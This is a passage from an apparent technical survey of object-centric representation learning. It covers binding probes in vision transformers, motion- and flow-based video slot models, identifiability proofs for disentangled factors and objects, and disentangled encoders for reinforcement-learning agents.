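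OrthoRF is hard to distinguish from a slot model. The designer fixes the number of dimensions, which are interchangeable, compete through a softmax and hold one object each. With three dimensions for four shapes, OrthoRF's FG-ARI was only 65%, while Rotating Features, which spreads objects across dimensions, still reached 94%. Synchrony is therefore a real alternative to storing objects separately, but OrthoRF, the version that separates them most cleanly, largely uses separate storage.

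### Do large vision transformers bind on their own?

A vision transformer has neither slots nor phases, only a vector for each patch of the image. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether two of these vectors reveal that their patches belong to the same object. They froze networks that other researchers had trained on images and fitted small probes, using photographs in which people had outlined every object. For patch vectors $x$ and $y$, the best probe computes

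$$P(\text{same object})=\sigma\big(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ reduce each vector to a short code, and the probe compares the two codes by multiplication.

Multiplying the codes of two patches makes it easier to tell whether they belong to the same object than adding them does. If one object has the code $+1$ and another $-1$, the product is $+1$ for two patches of the same object and $-1$ for patches of different objects. The sum is $+2$ or $-2$ for the same object and 0 for different ones, so no single threshold separates the cases. Probes that add did much worse. Li and colleagues had predicted this because self-attention also compares patches by multiplication.

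Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The accuracies below are for each network's best layer.

| Network | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Consistent features across altered views of an image | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | The same, with a larger network | 88.8% |
| Supervised transformer | Image labels | 84.2% |
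| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |

The architectures are similar, which suggests that the differences come from training. MAE, which learns by reconstructing pixels, barely beats a baseline that always gives the same answer. In DINOv2-Large, the signal also reflects more than the kind of object. On a test image with two identical red cars, the middle layers distinguished them, but later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together.

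To test whether the network uses the signal, Li and colleagues took the part of each vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image. In a separate test, they replaced that part with the average for the true object. They then retrained the layers that turn the vectors into masks and measured the average IoU.

| Task | Unchanged | Shuffled | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
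| Label each pixel by class | 44.1% | 39.2% | 43.6% |
| Separate individual objects | 35.1% | 28.2% | 37.0% |

Shuffling also raised DINO's own training loss from 0.618 to 0.675, so the shuffled information is useful for the task the network was trained on. That information may include more than binding. Li and colleagues assume that the probe separates binding cleanly from other features, and they do not claim a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks. The gain from the true averages is small, even though they came from the correct masks.

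### How far the signal reaches

An overall accuracy of 90% can hide failures on distant patches, because two random patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's output for same-object pairs depends on the distance $d$ between them, counted in patches. The results fit

$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c.$$

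For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches. With the fitted $\lambda$ of about 5.5, the part that depends on distance halves roughly every four patches. The probe was trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probability of 0.44 slightly favours the wrong answer. CLIP showed a similar decline, and in MAE the signal was too weak to measure one. The decline appeared with all three kinds of probe, but its size varied between them.

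Accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more. Large and small objects gave similar results at equal distances, so the drop comes mainly from the longer distances between patches in large objects. Partial hiding by other objects made no difference when Singal compared objects of equal size.

The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, about twice the gap for a plain measure of feature similarity. And it groups a part, such as a handle, with the whole mug as readily as it groups two patches of the mug. An agent relying on this signal could therefore struggle to grasp a mug by its handle, or to touch each ice floe in Frostbite only once.

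Neither study shows that this signal improves an agent's decisions. Li and colleagues tested it only for segmentation, and Singal measured only the probes. Both also trained their probes on human-drawn outlines, which an agent learning from reward would not have. A policy network might find the same signal through reward alone, but testing this would take a separate experiment, as would testing networks trained to predict the next state of a game.

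## What does motion reveal that a still image does not?

A model that groups pixels by colour splits a photographed zebra into black stripes and white ones. When the zebra walks, all its stripes move together while the grass behind them stays still. Pixels that keep moving together probably belong to one object, a cue researchers call common fate.

Optical flow gives each pixel two numbers, the distances it moves across and down between one frame and the next. If a zebra walks three pixels to the right, every stripe has the flow (3, 0) and the grass has (0, 0). The same two numbers describe the whole zebra, so a model that has to predict flow from its slots does well to give the zebra a single slot. A model that reconstructs frames one at a time gains no such advantage, because it can copy a frame without representing what moved.

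### Masks and keypoints from Atari frames

Some of the early work came from people who wanted better game-playing agents. Goel, Weng and Poupart (2018), in *Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on pairs of consecutive Atari frames. It compresses each pair into a code of 512 numbers, and from this code it predicts 20 masks $M^{(k)}$, a shift $t_k$ for each mask, and one shift $c$ for the camera. Together these give the flow at every pixel:

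$$F_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{20}M^{(k)}_{ij}\,t_k+c.$$

The network uses this flow to warp the second frame back into the first, and the loss measures how much the result differs from the real first frame. A good match requires masks that cover whatever moved.

The match alone does not determine the masks, since a mask value of 1 with a shift of 4 pixels gives the same flow as a mask value of 0.1 with a shift of 40 pixels. A penalty on large masks would favour the second solution, which is useless. Goel and colleagues therefore penalized the product $M^{(k)}t_k$, which is 4 in both cases.

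They trained the network on 100,000 frames of random play, copied its encoder into an agent, and added a second encoder for things that stand still. The agent then played for 10 million frames while the mask training continued. They tested it on 59 games with two standard learning algorithms, A2C and PPO. With A2C, the agent did notably better than the plain version on 26 games and worse on 3. With PPO, it did better on 25 and worse on 9. The larger network without the motion training was no better than plain A2C, and training the encoder to reproduce frames helped less than training it on motion.

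These gains are evidence that motion is a useful training signal, but they are little evidence for object-centric codes, because the policy never receives the masks. Its inputs are the second encoder's output and the 512-number code, which mixes all the objects together.

The errors in the masks show the limits of relying on motion. In Space Invaders the aliens march in formation, so the model put many of them into one mask. In Breakout it masked the two ends of the paddle but not the middle, because sliding a plain-coloured bar changes pixels only at its ends. In Beam Rider it masked the moving beams of light, which are decoration, and missed the small enemies. Common fate can therefore merge separate things, and it doesn't indicate which movements matter.

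Kulkarni, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control*, looked for points instead of masks. Their model, the Transporter, takes a source frame $x_s$ and a target frame $x_t$ from up to 20 frames apart. One network turns each frame into a feature map $\Phi$, and another picks a fixed number of keypoints, around which it draws soft spots to form a heat map $H$. The model then edits the source features:

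$$\hat\Phi=(1-H_s)(1-H_t)\,\Phi(x_s)+H_t\,\Phi(x_t).$$

In Pong, this erases the features where the ball was and where it will be, then pastes in the target frame's features at the ball's new position. A final network fills the hole and reconstructs the target frame, and the loss is the squared pixel error between the reconstruction and the real frame. Information about the target frame passes through only at the keypoints, so the keypoints have to be on the things that moved.

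Kulkarni and colleagues froze the Transporter and gave an agent the keypoint coordinates and the features at those points. The table shows mean scores after 100,000 steps of learning. Rainbow is an improved DQN, and SimPLe learns a world model and trains an agent in it.

| Game | Rainbow | SimPLe | Keypoint agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3.3 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 31.8 |
| Frostbite | 140 | 255 | 388 | 4,335 |
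| Ms. Pac-Man | 364 | 763 | 999 | 15,693 |
| Pong | −19.5 | 5.2 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Seaquest | 206 | 371 | 237 | 20,182 |

The keypoint agent came out ahead in four of the five games, which was impressive in 2019, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The count of 100,000 steps appears to exclude the random play used to train the Transporter. The training set had 100,000 pairs of frames, each from a separate stretch of up to 100 steps, so collecting it probably took far more than 100,000 steps. The agents also used different learning algorithms, so the results can't be attributed to the keypoints alone.

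A second experiment used no rewards. The agent learned to push each keypoint up, down, left or right, and then explored by choosing these pushes at random, each lasting 20 steps. A run of 100 actions chosen from 18 buttons has $18^{100}$ possibilities, while the same run made of five pushes, each moving one of five keypoints in one of four directions, has $20^5$, or 3.2 million. The agent reached several rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which random button presses achieve almost nothing, by moving only the keypoint it could control best, usually the player's own figure.

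The Transporter cannot handle moving backgrounds, and Kulkarni and colleagues had to set the number of keypoints for each game. They also warn that keypoints learned from random play are not enough for games where new objects or screens appear later. Delfosse and colleagues later trained Atari object detectors using flow and a loss that matches each object to itself in the next frame.

### Slots that carry over to the next frame

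Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, extended Slot Attention to video. Their model, SAVi, handles each frame in two steps:

$$\hat S_t=\text{correct}(S_t,x_t),\qquad S_{t+1}=\text{predict}(\hat S_t).$$

The correction is ordinary Slot Attention, except that it starts from the slots $S_t$ carried over from the previous frame. The prediction is a small transformer in which the slots exchange information, so that it can learn how objects move and collide. A decoder then turns each corrected slot $k$ into a picture of the flow, $y^k_t$, and a mask, $m^k_t$. With $f_t$ for the true flow, the loss is

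$$L=\sum_t\Big\lVert\sum_k m^k_t\,y^k_t-f_t\Big\rVert^2.$$

SAVi takes ordinary frames as input and uses optical flow only as a training target, so after training it can also segment a scene in which nothing moves.

Carrying slots from frame to frame matters for the score as well as for an agent. On video, researchers compute FG-ARI over all frames at once, so a slot that switches objects counts as an error even if each frame looks right on its own. On simple synthetic videos, Slot Attention applied to each frame separately scored 7.3%, while SAVi scored 92.8% with pixel reconstruction as its only objective.

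Flow became necessary on harder videos. MOVi++ shows scanned household objects tumbling in front of real photographs. SCALOR, which had scored 81.2% on a version with plain shapes, fell to 22.7% there. SAVi also failed to find meaningful objects without flow. With flow as its prediction target and a box around each object in the first frame as a hint, it reached 77.4%. A single point per object worked equally well as a hint, and flow estimated by an unsupervised network was about as good as the simulator's exact flow. Clustering the flow directly gave only 32.6%, so SAVi did more than group pixels by their flow. But the hints are a form of label, and performance dropped considerably without them.

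### Parked cars and moving cameras

An object at rest in front of a fixed camera has zero flow, just like the wall behind it. If the camera moves, everything has flow, and the amount depends on distance as well as on the object's own movement. *SAVi++* (Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues, 2022) therefore added depth as a target, since a parked car is nearer than the wall behind it whether or not anything moves. The model predicts $\log(1+d)$ for a distance $d$, which emphasises nearby things. Going from 5 to 6 metres changes the target by 0.15, but going from 50 to 51 metres changes it by only 0.02.

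The table gives video FG-ARI in percent. Every method received the true boxes for the first frame, and the method in the first row keeps those boxes in the same place in later frames.

| Method | MOVi-C: all objects moving | MOVi-D: most at rest | MOVi-E: camera moving too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes left in place | 11.8 | 68.0 | 54.7 |
| SAVi | 77.6 | 59.6 | 55.3 |
| SAVi++ | 81.9 | 86.0 | 84.1 |

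SAVi performed worse than a baseline of motionless boxes when most objects were at rest. SAVi++ adds a depth target, uses a larger encoder, and trains on randomly cropped frames. Removing the depth target reduced performance the most, especially when the camera moved.

The margin was smaller on real driving videos. Boxes predicted from SAVi++'s slots had a mean IoU of 49.7% with the true boxes, compared with 44.3% for boxes left in their starting positions and 67.6% for a supervised model. SAVi++ also used sparse depth readings from a laser scanner, which an agent playing a game would not have.

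### Predicting where features go

VideoSAUR needs neither flow nor depth. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2023), in *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities*, built its target from the features of a frozen DINO network. Let $A^{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between patch $i$ in the current frame and patch $j$ a little later, usually in the next frame. A softmax turns the similarities into a distribution over where patch $i$ may have gone,

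$$P^{ij}=\frac{e^{A^{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_n e^{A^{in}/\tau}},$$

leaving out patches with negative similarity. From the current slots, the decoder must predict this distribution, and the loss is the cross-entropy between its prediction $y$ and the target:

$$L_{\text{sim}}=-\sum_i\sum_j P^{ij}\log y^{ij}.$$

The temperature that worked best, $\tau=0.075$, turns similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 into probabilities of about 0.935, 0.065 and 0.0001. The target therefore puts most of its weight on where the patch went and a little on other patches that look like it. That small weight is useful when nothing moves, because patches of the same object tend to look alike. For example, patches of a dog resemble each other more than they resemble the lawn.

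On MOVi-C, training with this loss instead of feature reconstruction raised FG-ARI from 40.2% to 60.8%. On YouTube-VIS, a collection of varied real videos, this loss alone scored 26.2%, compared with 35.4% for feature reconstruction, and using both losses scored highest at 39.5%. These numbers warrant some caution because dividing the YouTube clips into fixed rectangular blocks already scores 24%.

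VideoSAUR coped well with camera motion. Its score with the similarity loss alone was 55.7% on MOVi-D and 62.5% on MOVi-E, while that of a flow-trained SAVi fell from 19.4% to 2.7%. (SAVi's scores here are far below those in the table above, probably because this version had no first-frame boxes.)

### Keeping a slot on its object

VideoSAUR's 39.5% was for clips of six frames. On whole videos of up to 76 frames, it scored 28.9%. It starts each frame's slots from the previous frame's slots, but its loss does not penalize a slot for drifting to another object.

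SlotContrast adds one. *Slot Contrastive Networks*, an earlier model from 2020, already trained a classifier to tell whether two vectors from consecutive frames came from the same slot. Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, combined a related idea with feature reconstruction. For slot $i$, their loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s^i_{t-1},\,s^i_t)/\tau}}{\sum_{n\ne i}e^{\mathrm{sim}(s^i_{t-1},\,s^n_t)/\tau}},$$

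where sim is cosine similarity. It falls when a slot resembles itself one frame earlier and differs from the others.

The sum runs over the other slots of every video in the training batch. If it covered only one video, the loss could be low even if the slots just kept their different starting vectors and encoded nothing about the picture. But all videos start from the same set of vectors, so slot 3 in one video would then look just like slot 3 in the next, and the loss across the batch would be high. On MOVi-C, FG-ARI was 49.7% with reconstruction only, 54.8% with contrast inside each video and 69.3% with contrast across the batch. On YouTube-VIS, the same three setups gave 35.3%, 35.7% and 38.0%, a much smaller gain.

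The newest model in the table below, SRL, is built on SlotContrast. *From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles* (Seong, Moon and Heo, 2026) describes a problem with the two sets of masks that a slot model produces. The encoder's masks, which are its attention shares, have sharp edges but include stray patches far from the object, while the decoder's masks are coherent but blurred. Each makes the other worse, because noisy slots push the decoder towards averaged output, and that blurred output gives the encoder no signal about edges.

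SRL uses the encoder and decoder to improve each other. One loss trains the decoder's feature for each patch to be most similar to that patch's pretrained feature, less similar to those of other patches the encoder assigned to the same slot, and least similar to all others. A corresponding loss in the other direction uses the decoder's masks to clean up the encoder's features. On MOVi-C, the two losses together raised mBO from 31.4% to 35.1% but left FG-ARI unchanged. FG-ARI rose from 70.8% to 74.3% only when an extra term early in training discouraged slots from covering the same object.

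Each cell gives FG-ARI and then mBO, in percent, over whole videos and without hints.

| Model | MOVi-C | MOVi-E | YouTube-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVi, trained on pixels | 22.2 / 13.6 | 42.8 / 16.0 | – |
| VideoSAUR | 64.8 / 38.9 | 73.9 / 35.6 | 28.9 / 26.3 |
| SlotContrast | 69.3 / 32.7 | 82.9 / 29.2 | 38.0 / 33.7 |
| SRL | 74.3 / 34.5 | 81.9 / 29.3 | 42.9 / 35.6 |

VideoSAUR still has the best-fitting masks on the synthetic videos. Seong and colleagues attribute this to its focus on motion, which suits rigid objects that only shift and turn. People and animals bend, so their parts do not all move the same way.

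### Out of sight

An object hidden behind another has no visible pixels, so it has no motion to follow. SAVi can swap the identities of objects in heavily occluded scenes. In SAVi++, a slot whose object leaves the frame tends to bind to something new, and an agent that identified the object by its slot would then be following the wrong thing.

Manasyan and colleagues tested this on MOVi-C videos in which objects disappear completely and come back. For those objects alone, mBO was 21% with SlotContrast, up from a very low 16% with feature reconstruction. The contrastive loss compares only neighbouring frames, so it never directly compares an object's slots from before and after the gap. The slots are steadier over shorter spans. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, for example, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) could plan with SlotContrast's codes without matching slots between frames.

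Researchers were still working on keeping slots consistent over time in mid-2026. *Cycle Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) aims for agreement between forward and backward passes through a clip, and *Internalizing Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning without Explicit Regularization* (2026) aims to keep slots steady without a separate loss term. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) matches slots between frames instead of predicting the next frame's slots. *TSA* (2026) controls when each slot is active to help slots persist.

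## Can factors and objects be recovered without labels, even in principle?

A model can reconstruct every image perfectly and still represent the scene with the wrong variables. For example, a decoder can redraw the two sliding blocks equally well from the sum-and-difference code or from a code with one entry per block. Unlabelled images alone are not enough to determine which code is right, so a method for recovering single factors, such as height or colour, needs some further assumption about the world. Whole objects are easier to recover. Researchers have proved that a model can recover them without labels, but their proofs assume conditions that real scenes often violate.

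### What counts as disentangled?

Researchers who study disentanglement usually assume that an image is generated in two steps. A few independent factors $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$ are sampled from $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$, and a fixed process then turns them into the image $x$. A code $r(x)$ is disentangled if changing one factor changes only the entry or entries reserved for that factor.

Researchers have not agreed on a formal version of this idea, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) note in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They compared six scores. One of them, the mutual information gap, finds the two entries $r_{j_1}$ and $r_{j_2}$ that hold the most information about each factor, and measures how far the better one is ahead:

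$$\text{MIG}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{I(r_{j_1};z_k)-I(r_{j_2};z_k)}{H(z_k)}.$$

The entropy $H(z_k)$ is the total information in factor $k$. A code scores 1 if it stores each factor completely in its own entry, and 0 if it spreads every factor evenly over two entries.

The best-known method for learning a disentangled code is the β-VAE, an autoencoder that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

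With $\beta=1$ this is the standard variational lower bound, the kind of objective that AIR uses. The β-VAE usually sets $\beta$ higher, and its prior $p(z)$ is a normal distribution with independent entries. Averaged over all images, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. A higher $\beta$ therefore limits how much the code can say about the image and also pushes its entries towards independence. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) explain the hope behind this in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*: if the true factors are the most efficient way to compress an image, a model short of capacity should find them.

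### Two paddles and a rotation

Suppose the heights of the two paddles in Pong, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

$$u_1=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both new numbers have mean 0 and variance $(1+1)/2=1$. They are jointly normal and their covariance is $(1-1)/2=0$, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent standard normals. But if the left paddle moves from 1 to 2 while the right one stays at 0, both entries of the rotated code change, from (0.71, 0.71) to (1.41, 1.41).

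A decoder that rotates the code back and then draws the paddles produces the same images with the same frequencies as before. Someone who sees only the images therefore cannot tell whether the world's factors are the two heights or their difference and sum, and a code that is disentangled under one description is entangled under the other.

Locatello and colleagues proved that the same trick works beyond normal distributions. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one maps leave the distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere. Their construction converts each factor to a normal variable, rotates, and converts back. For example, if the paddle heights are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the heights (0.84, 0.5) become (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation gives (0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.76,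 0.76). More data would not distinguish the original factors from the mixed ones, because both have the same distribution.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible world, but a method can still work if its inductive biases, the assumptions that make it favour some solutions over others, suit the data. One such bias in the β-VAE comes from its encoder, which adds independent noise to each entry of the code. If the image determines one factor more precisely than another, the entries that encode them need different amounts of noise, and rotating them would make the noise correlated. The encoder cannot represent correlated noise, so the loss can favour the unrotated code. This preference disappears when the entries need equal noise, as they do for two identical paddles.

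### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested how well such biases work in practice by training six methods, including the β-VAE, at six regularisation strengths on seven sets of images. They repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which made more than 12,000 models. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The other 41% was due to the seed, and a model with a poor setting often outscored one with a good setting because it had a better seed.

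Luck would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs, but computing disentanglement scores requires the true factors. Measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Reusing the settings that scored best on a labelled data set helped little, as the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one on the new data set only 59.3% of the time.

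They also tested the claim that disentangled codes allow later tasks to be learned from fewer examples. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict the factors from the code, once with 100 examples and once with 10,000, and divided the first accuracy by the second. Higher disentanglement did not reliably raise this ratio. This is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because the methods seldom produced well-disentangled codes and predicting factors is only one kind of task.

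### Information that breaks the tie

The rotated paddles are indistinguishable from the real ones only when the images come as an unordered set. Four kinds of extra information would reveal the difference.

| Extra information | What gives the rotated code away | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time | If the left height correlates 0.9 with its previous value and the right one 0.5, then $u_1$ now correlates 0.2 with $u_2$ a step later. The true heights do not predict each other. | Factors evolve independently and in distinguishable ways |
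| Known actions | The "up" button moves one paddle but changes both entries. | The agent knows its action, and each action directly affects few factors |
| Sparse interventions | An unknown event moves one paddle between two images, and both entries change. | Over the whole data set, such events change each factor separately |
| Weak labels | In pairs of images that share the left paddle's height, neither entry stays the same. | Someone can pair images correctly, for every factor |

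The general proofs need more than this, since a neural network can mix factors in many ways besides rotation. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) lists results of this kind for temporal structure, multiple views and interventions. It also notes that such assumptions can identify the factors in familiar images but do not guarantee a correct code for new combinations. If the two paddles were always at similar heights in training, the table does not determine what a screen with the paddles far apart looks like. A guarantee for new combinations requires a restriction on how scenes turn into pixels.

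### When objects are recoverable

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave the first such proof for objects in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. They represent each object $k$ by a slot $z_k$ of $M$ numbers, and a generator $f$ turns all the slots into an image. They impose two conditions on $f$.

*Compositionality* means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. That slot can differ from image to image, so objects can move.

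*Irreducibility* means that the parts of an object share information. Let $J_S$ be the matrix of derivatives of a group of pixels $S$ with respect to the object's slot. Its rank counts how many independent numbers those pixels respond to. However one splits the object's pixels into $S_1$ and $S_2$, irreducibility requires

$$\operatorname{rank}J_{S_1\cup S_2}<\operatorname{rank}J_{S_1}+\operatorname{rank}J_{S_2}.$$

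If a square can slide horizontally and vertically, each half depends on the same two position coordinates, so each half has rank 2. The whole square also has rank 2, which is less than the sum of the ranks of its halves ($2<2+2$), so it meets the condition for a single object. If one slot held two balls that moved separately, their combined rank would equal the sum of their individual ranks ($4=2+2$). The condition would fail, and the balls would count as two objects.

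Under these conditions, suppose an encoder is invertible, uses no more numbers than the true slots, and is paired with a decoder that also lets each pixel depend on only one slot. The theorem then guarantees that each learned slot is a one-to-one function of exactly one true slot, though the slots may be in a different order. This is because a learned slot that described pixels from two objects would be too small to hold all the information those pixels need. Some of it would have to go into another slot, so a pixel would depend on both slots, which the decoder does not allow.

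The rotated paddles break this rule because every paddle pixel would depend on both entries. The theorem also allows objects to be correlated, as cups and tables are, whereas the usual theory of disentanglement assumes independent factors. However, its guarantee is weaker, because a ball's horizontal and vertical positions can still be mixed in any reversible way inside the ball's slot. Separating them requires a further assumption, such as the fixed blocks in Majellaro and colleagues' model.

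Brady and colleagues measured violations of compositionality by multiplying, at each pixel, the sensitivities to every pair of slots:

$$C=\sum_n\sum_{j<k}\left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j}\right\|\left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}\right\|.$$

Among 180 small models trained on artificial data, those with a low $C$ and a low reconstruction error recovered the true slots. MONet, Slot Attention and a simpler autoencoder showed the same general pattern on images of two to four flat shapes, although their training did not penalise $C$. Their slots were larger than the theorem allows, and the extra capacity seemed to store information about other objects, which the decoder ignored.

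### From familiar scenes to new combinations

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to unseen combinations in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*. Their training images show each object in all its possible states, but only some pairings of those states. They proved that a decoder draws the missing pairings correctly if, in addition to the earlier conditions, it is additive, meaning that it draws each slot separately and sums the pictures:

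$$\hat f(z)=\sum_k \varphi_k(z_k).$$

This says nothing about the encoder, which has never received such an image. The remedy is to make some. The model swaps slots between two training images to get a new combination $z'$, draws it, encodes the drawing with the encoder $\hat g$, and pays a penalty for any difference:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat g(\hat f(z'))-z'\big\rVert^2.$$

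They added these changes to Slot Attention one at a time and tested each version on images of two shapes against a black background. The table gives $R^2$, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Slots recovered, familiar pairings | Slots recovered, new pairings | Image copied, new pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With the consistency penalty too | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
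| With fixed instead of random starting slots too | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Slots that were near-perfect on familiar scenes did not automatically generalize to unfamiliar ones, much as AIR's separate codes failed on images with a third digit. Most of the gain in recovering the slots came from training on recombined scenes. Recombining slots at random may not scale well, though, because in richer scenes it could put two backgrounds into one image.

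### Occlusion, reflections and hidden objects

Wiedemer and colleagues left out all images in which the shapes overlap, because the theory doesn't hold when they do. A pixel on the border between two overlapping objects depends on both, and so does a pixel that shows a reflection or something behind tinted glass. Slot Attention's decoder handles overlap by making its masks compete, but then one slot affects how another is drawn, so the decoder isn't additive.

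The *Interaction Asymmetry* paper relaxes the rule. Brady and colleagues there assume only that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. The generator may then take the form

$$f(z)=\sum_k f^k(z_k)+\sum_{|\alpha|\le n}c_\alpha z^\alpha,$$

where the second sum contains products of properties from different objects, up to degree $n$. The proofs cover $n$ up to 2, and the earlier object theorem is the case $n=0$. With $n=2$, a pixel on a shiny cube can depend on the product of one property of the cube and one property of the cylinder it reflects.

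The idea was tested with a transformer autoencoder that has no Slot Attention. Its training loss includes one penalty for pixels that draw on several slots and another for using more capacity than needed. On flat shapes, the two penalties raised a score for how far each pixel depends on a single slot from 57.0% to 95.0%, while Slot Attention with its usual decoder scored 91.4%. On CLEVR6, they raised the score from 54.8% to 83.8%, while Slot Attention scored 95.3%. Part of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since CLEVR6 contains reflections, which the transformer could draw but Slot Attention's simpler decoder could not.

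Complete occlusion is a harder problem because all of these proofs need an invertible generator, one that always gives different images for different scenes. When a ball is entirely behind a box, many scenes give the same image, so no encoder can recover the ball's position from that frame.

These results all restrict the decoder because the same structure is hard to impose directly on an encoder. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an image has at least as many numbers as the cube of the number of factors, the encoder's first and second derivatives at any one image can take almost any values. A 128-by-128 colour frame has 49,152 numbers, so it meets this condition for up to 36 factors. The encoder keeps some structure along the directions in which real images vary, but nobody knows those directions in advance for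 unseen combinations of factors.

An encoder might still learn the structure from enough data. In experiments on realistic synthetic images, encoders trained without a decoder often failed on new combinations and needed large-scale pretraining to improve. Models with a suitable decoder improved without extra data, either by searching for the code that reproduces the image or by training the encoder on recombined scenes.

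### Agents with disentangled codes

*DARLA*, by Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), is the classic argument for giving an agent disentangled representations. The agent first trains a β-VAE on unlabelled frames. It then freezes the encoder, learns a policy from reward, and is tested in a changed environment without further training.

In one experiment, the agent walked through a 3D room, earning a point for each can or balloon and losing one for each hat or cake. While learning the policy, it saw balloons and cakes in both green and pink rooms, but hats and cans only in green ones. It was then tested with hats and cans in a pink room. In another experiment, the agent learned to reach for an object with a simulated robot arm and was then tested with new camera angles and object colours, or in the real world.

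DARLA improved on the ordinary agents by a median of 2.7 times across tasks and learning algorithms. It also beat versions that used an entangled β-VAE or a plain autoencoder trained on the same frames. When Higgins and colleagues varied $\beta$ in the room task, disentanglement and transfer had a correlation of 0.6.

However, the combination of object and room was new only to the policy, because the encoder's training frames showed every object in every room. The disentangled encoders also discarded information. In the arm task, the disentangled encoder used 8 of its 32 entries while the entangled one used all 32, so the agent may have gained from losing irrelevant detail. In the room task, the $\beta$ needed for disentangling made the β-VAE lose the objects, so Higgins and colleagues had to train it to reconstruct another network's features instead of pixels.

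Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*. A robot finger had to touch a cube or push it to a target. The researchers trained 240 encoders, half of them β-VAEs and the other half a variant that uses weak labels. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on top of them, using cubes in four colours. They tested the policies on colours that only the encoders had been trained on, then on colours and a shape that were new to both the encoders and the policies, and finally on a real robot.

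In the reaching task, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with success on colours from the encoder's training data, but none correlated with success on new colours. Disentangled codes also tend to be more informative, so Träuble and colleagues adjusted for how accurately a small network could predict the factors from each code, and the remaining correlations vanished. They then encouraged the policies to rely on few entries of the code, which should favour disentangled codes. Generalisation improved overall, but still had no clear link to disentanglement. The small network's accuracy under the same kind of shift predicted generalisation better than disentanglement did.

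This weakens DARLA's case, since its correlation of 0.6 was not adjusted this way. But it does not refute DARLA's room result, because the finger dealt with only one object and never with a new pairing of familiar things.

Factors in games are often correlated, which is a problem for methods that push the entries of a code towards independence. If fast enemies are usually red, independent entries cannot represent speed and colour faithfully. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a measure that counts only the dependence that remains once other information is known. There is also evidence against DARLA's approach of learning to see before learning to act. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), even autoencoders trained on the task's own images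 did worse under distribution shift than encoders trained from scratch, though the experiment did not measure disentanglement.

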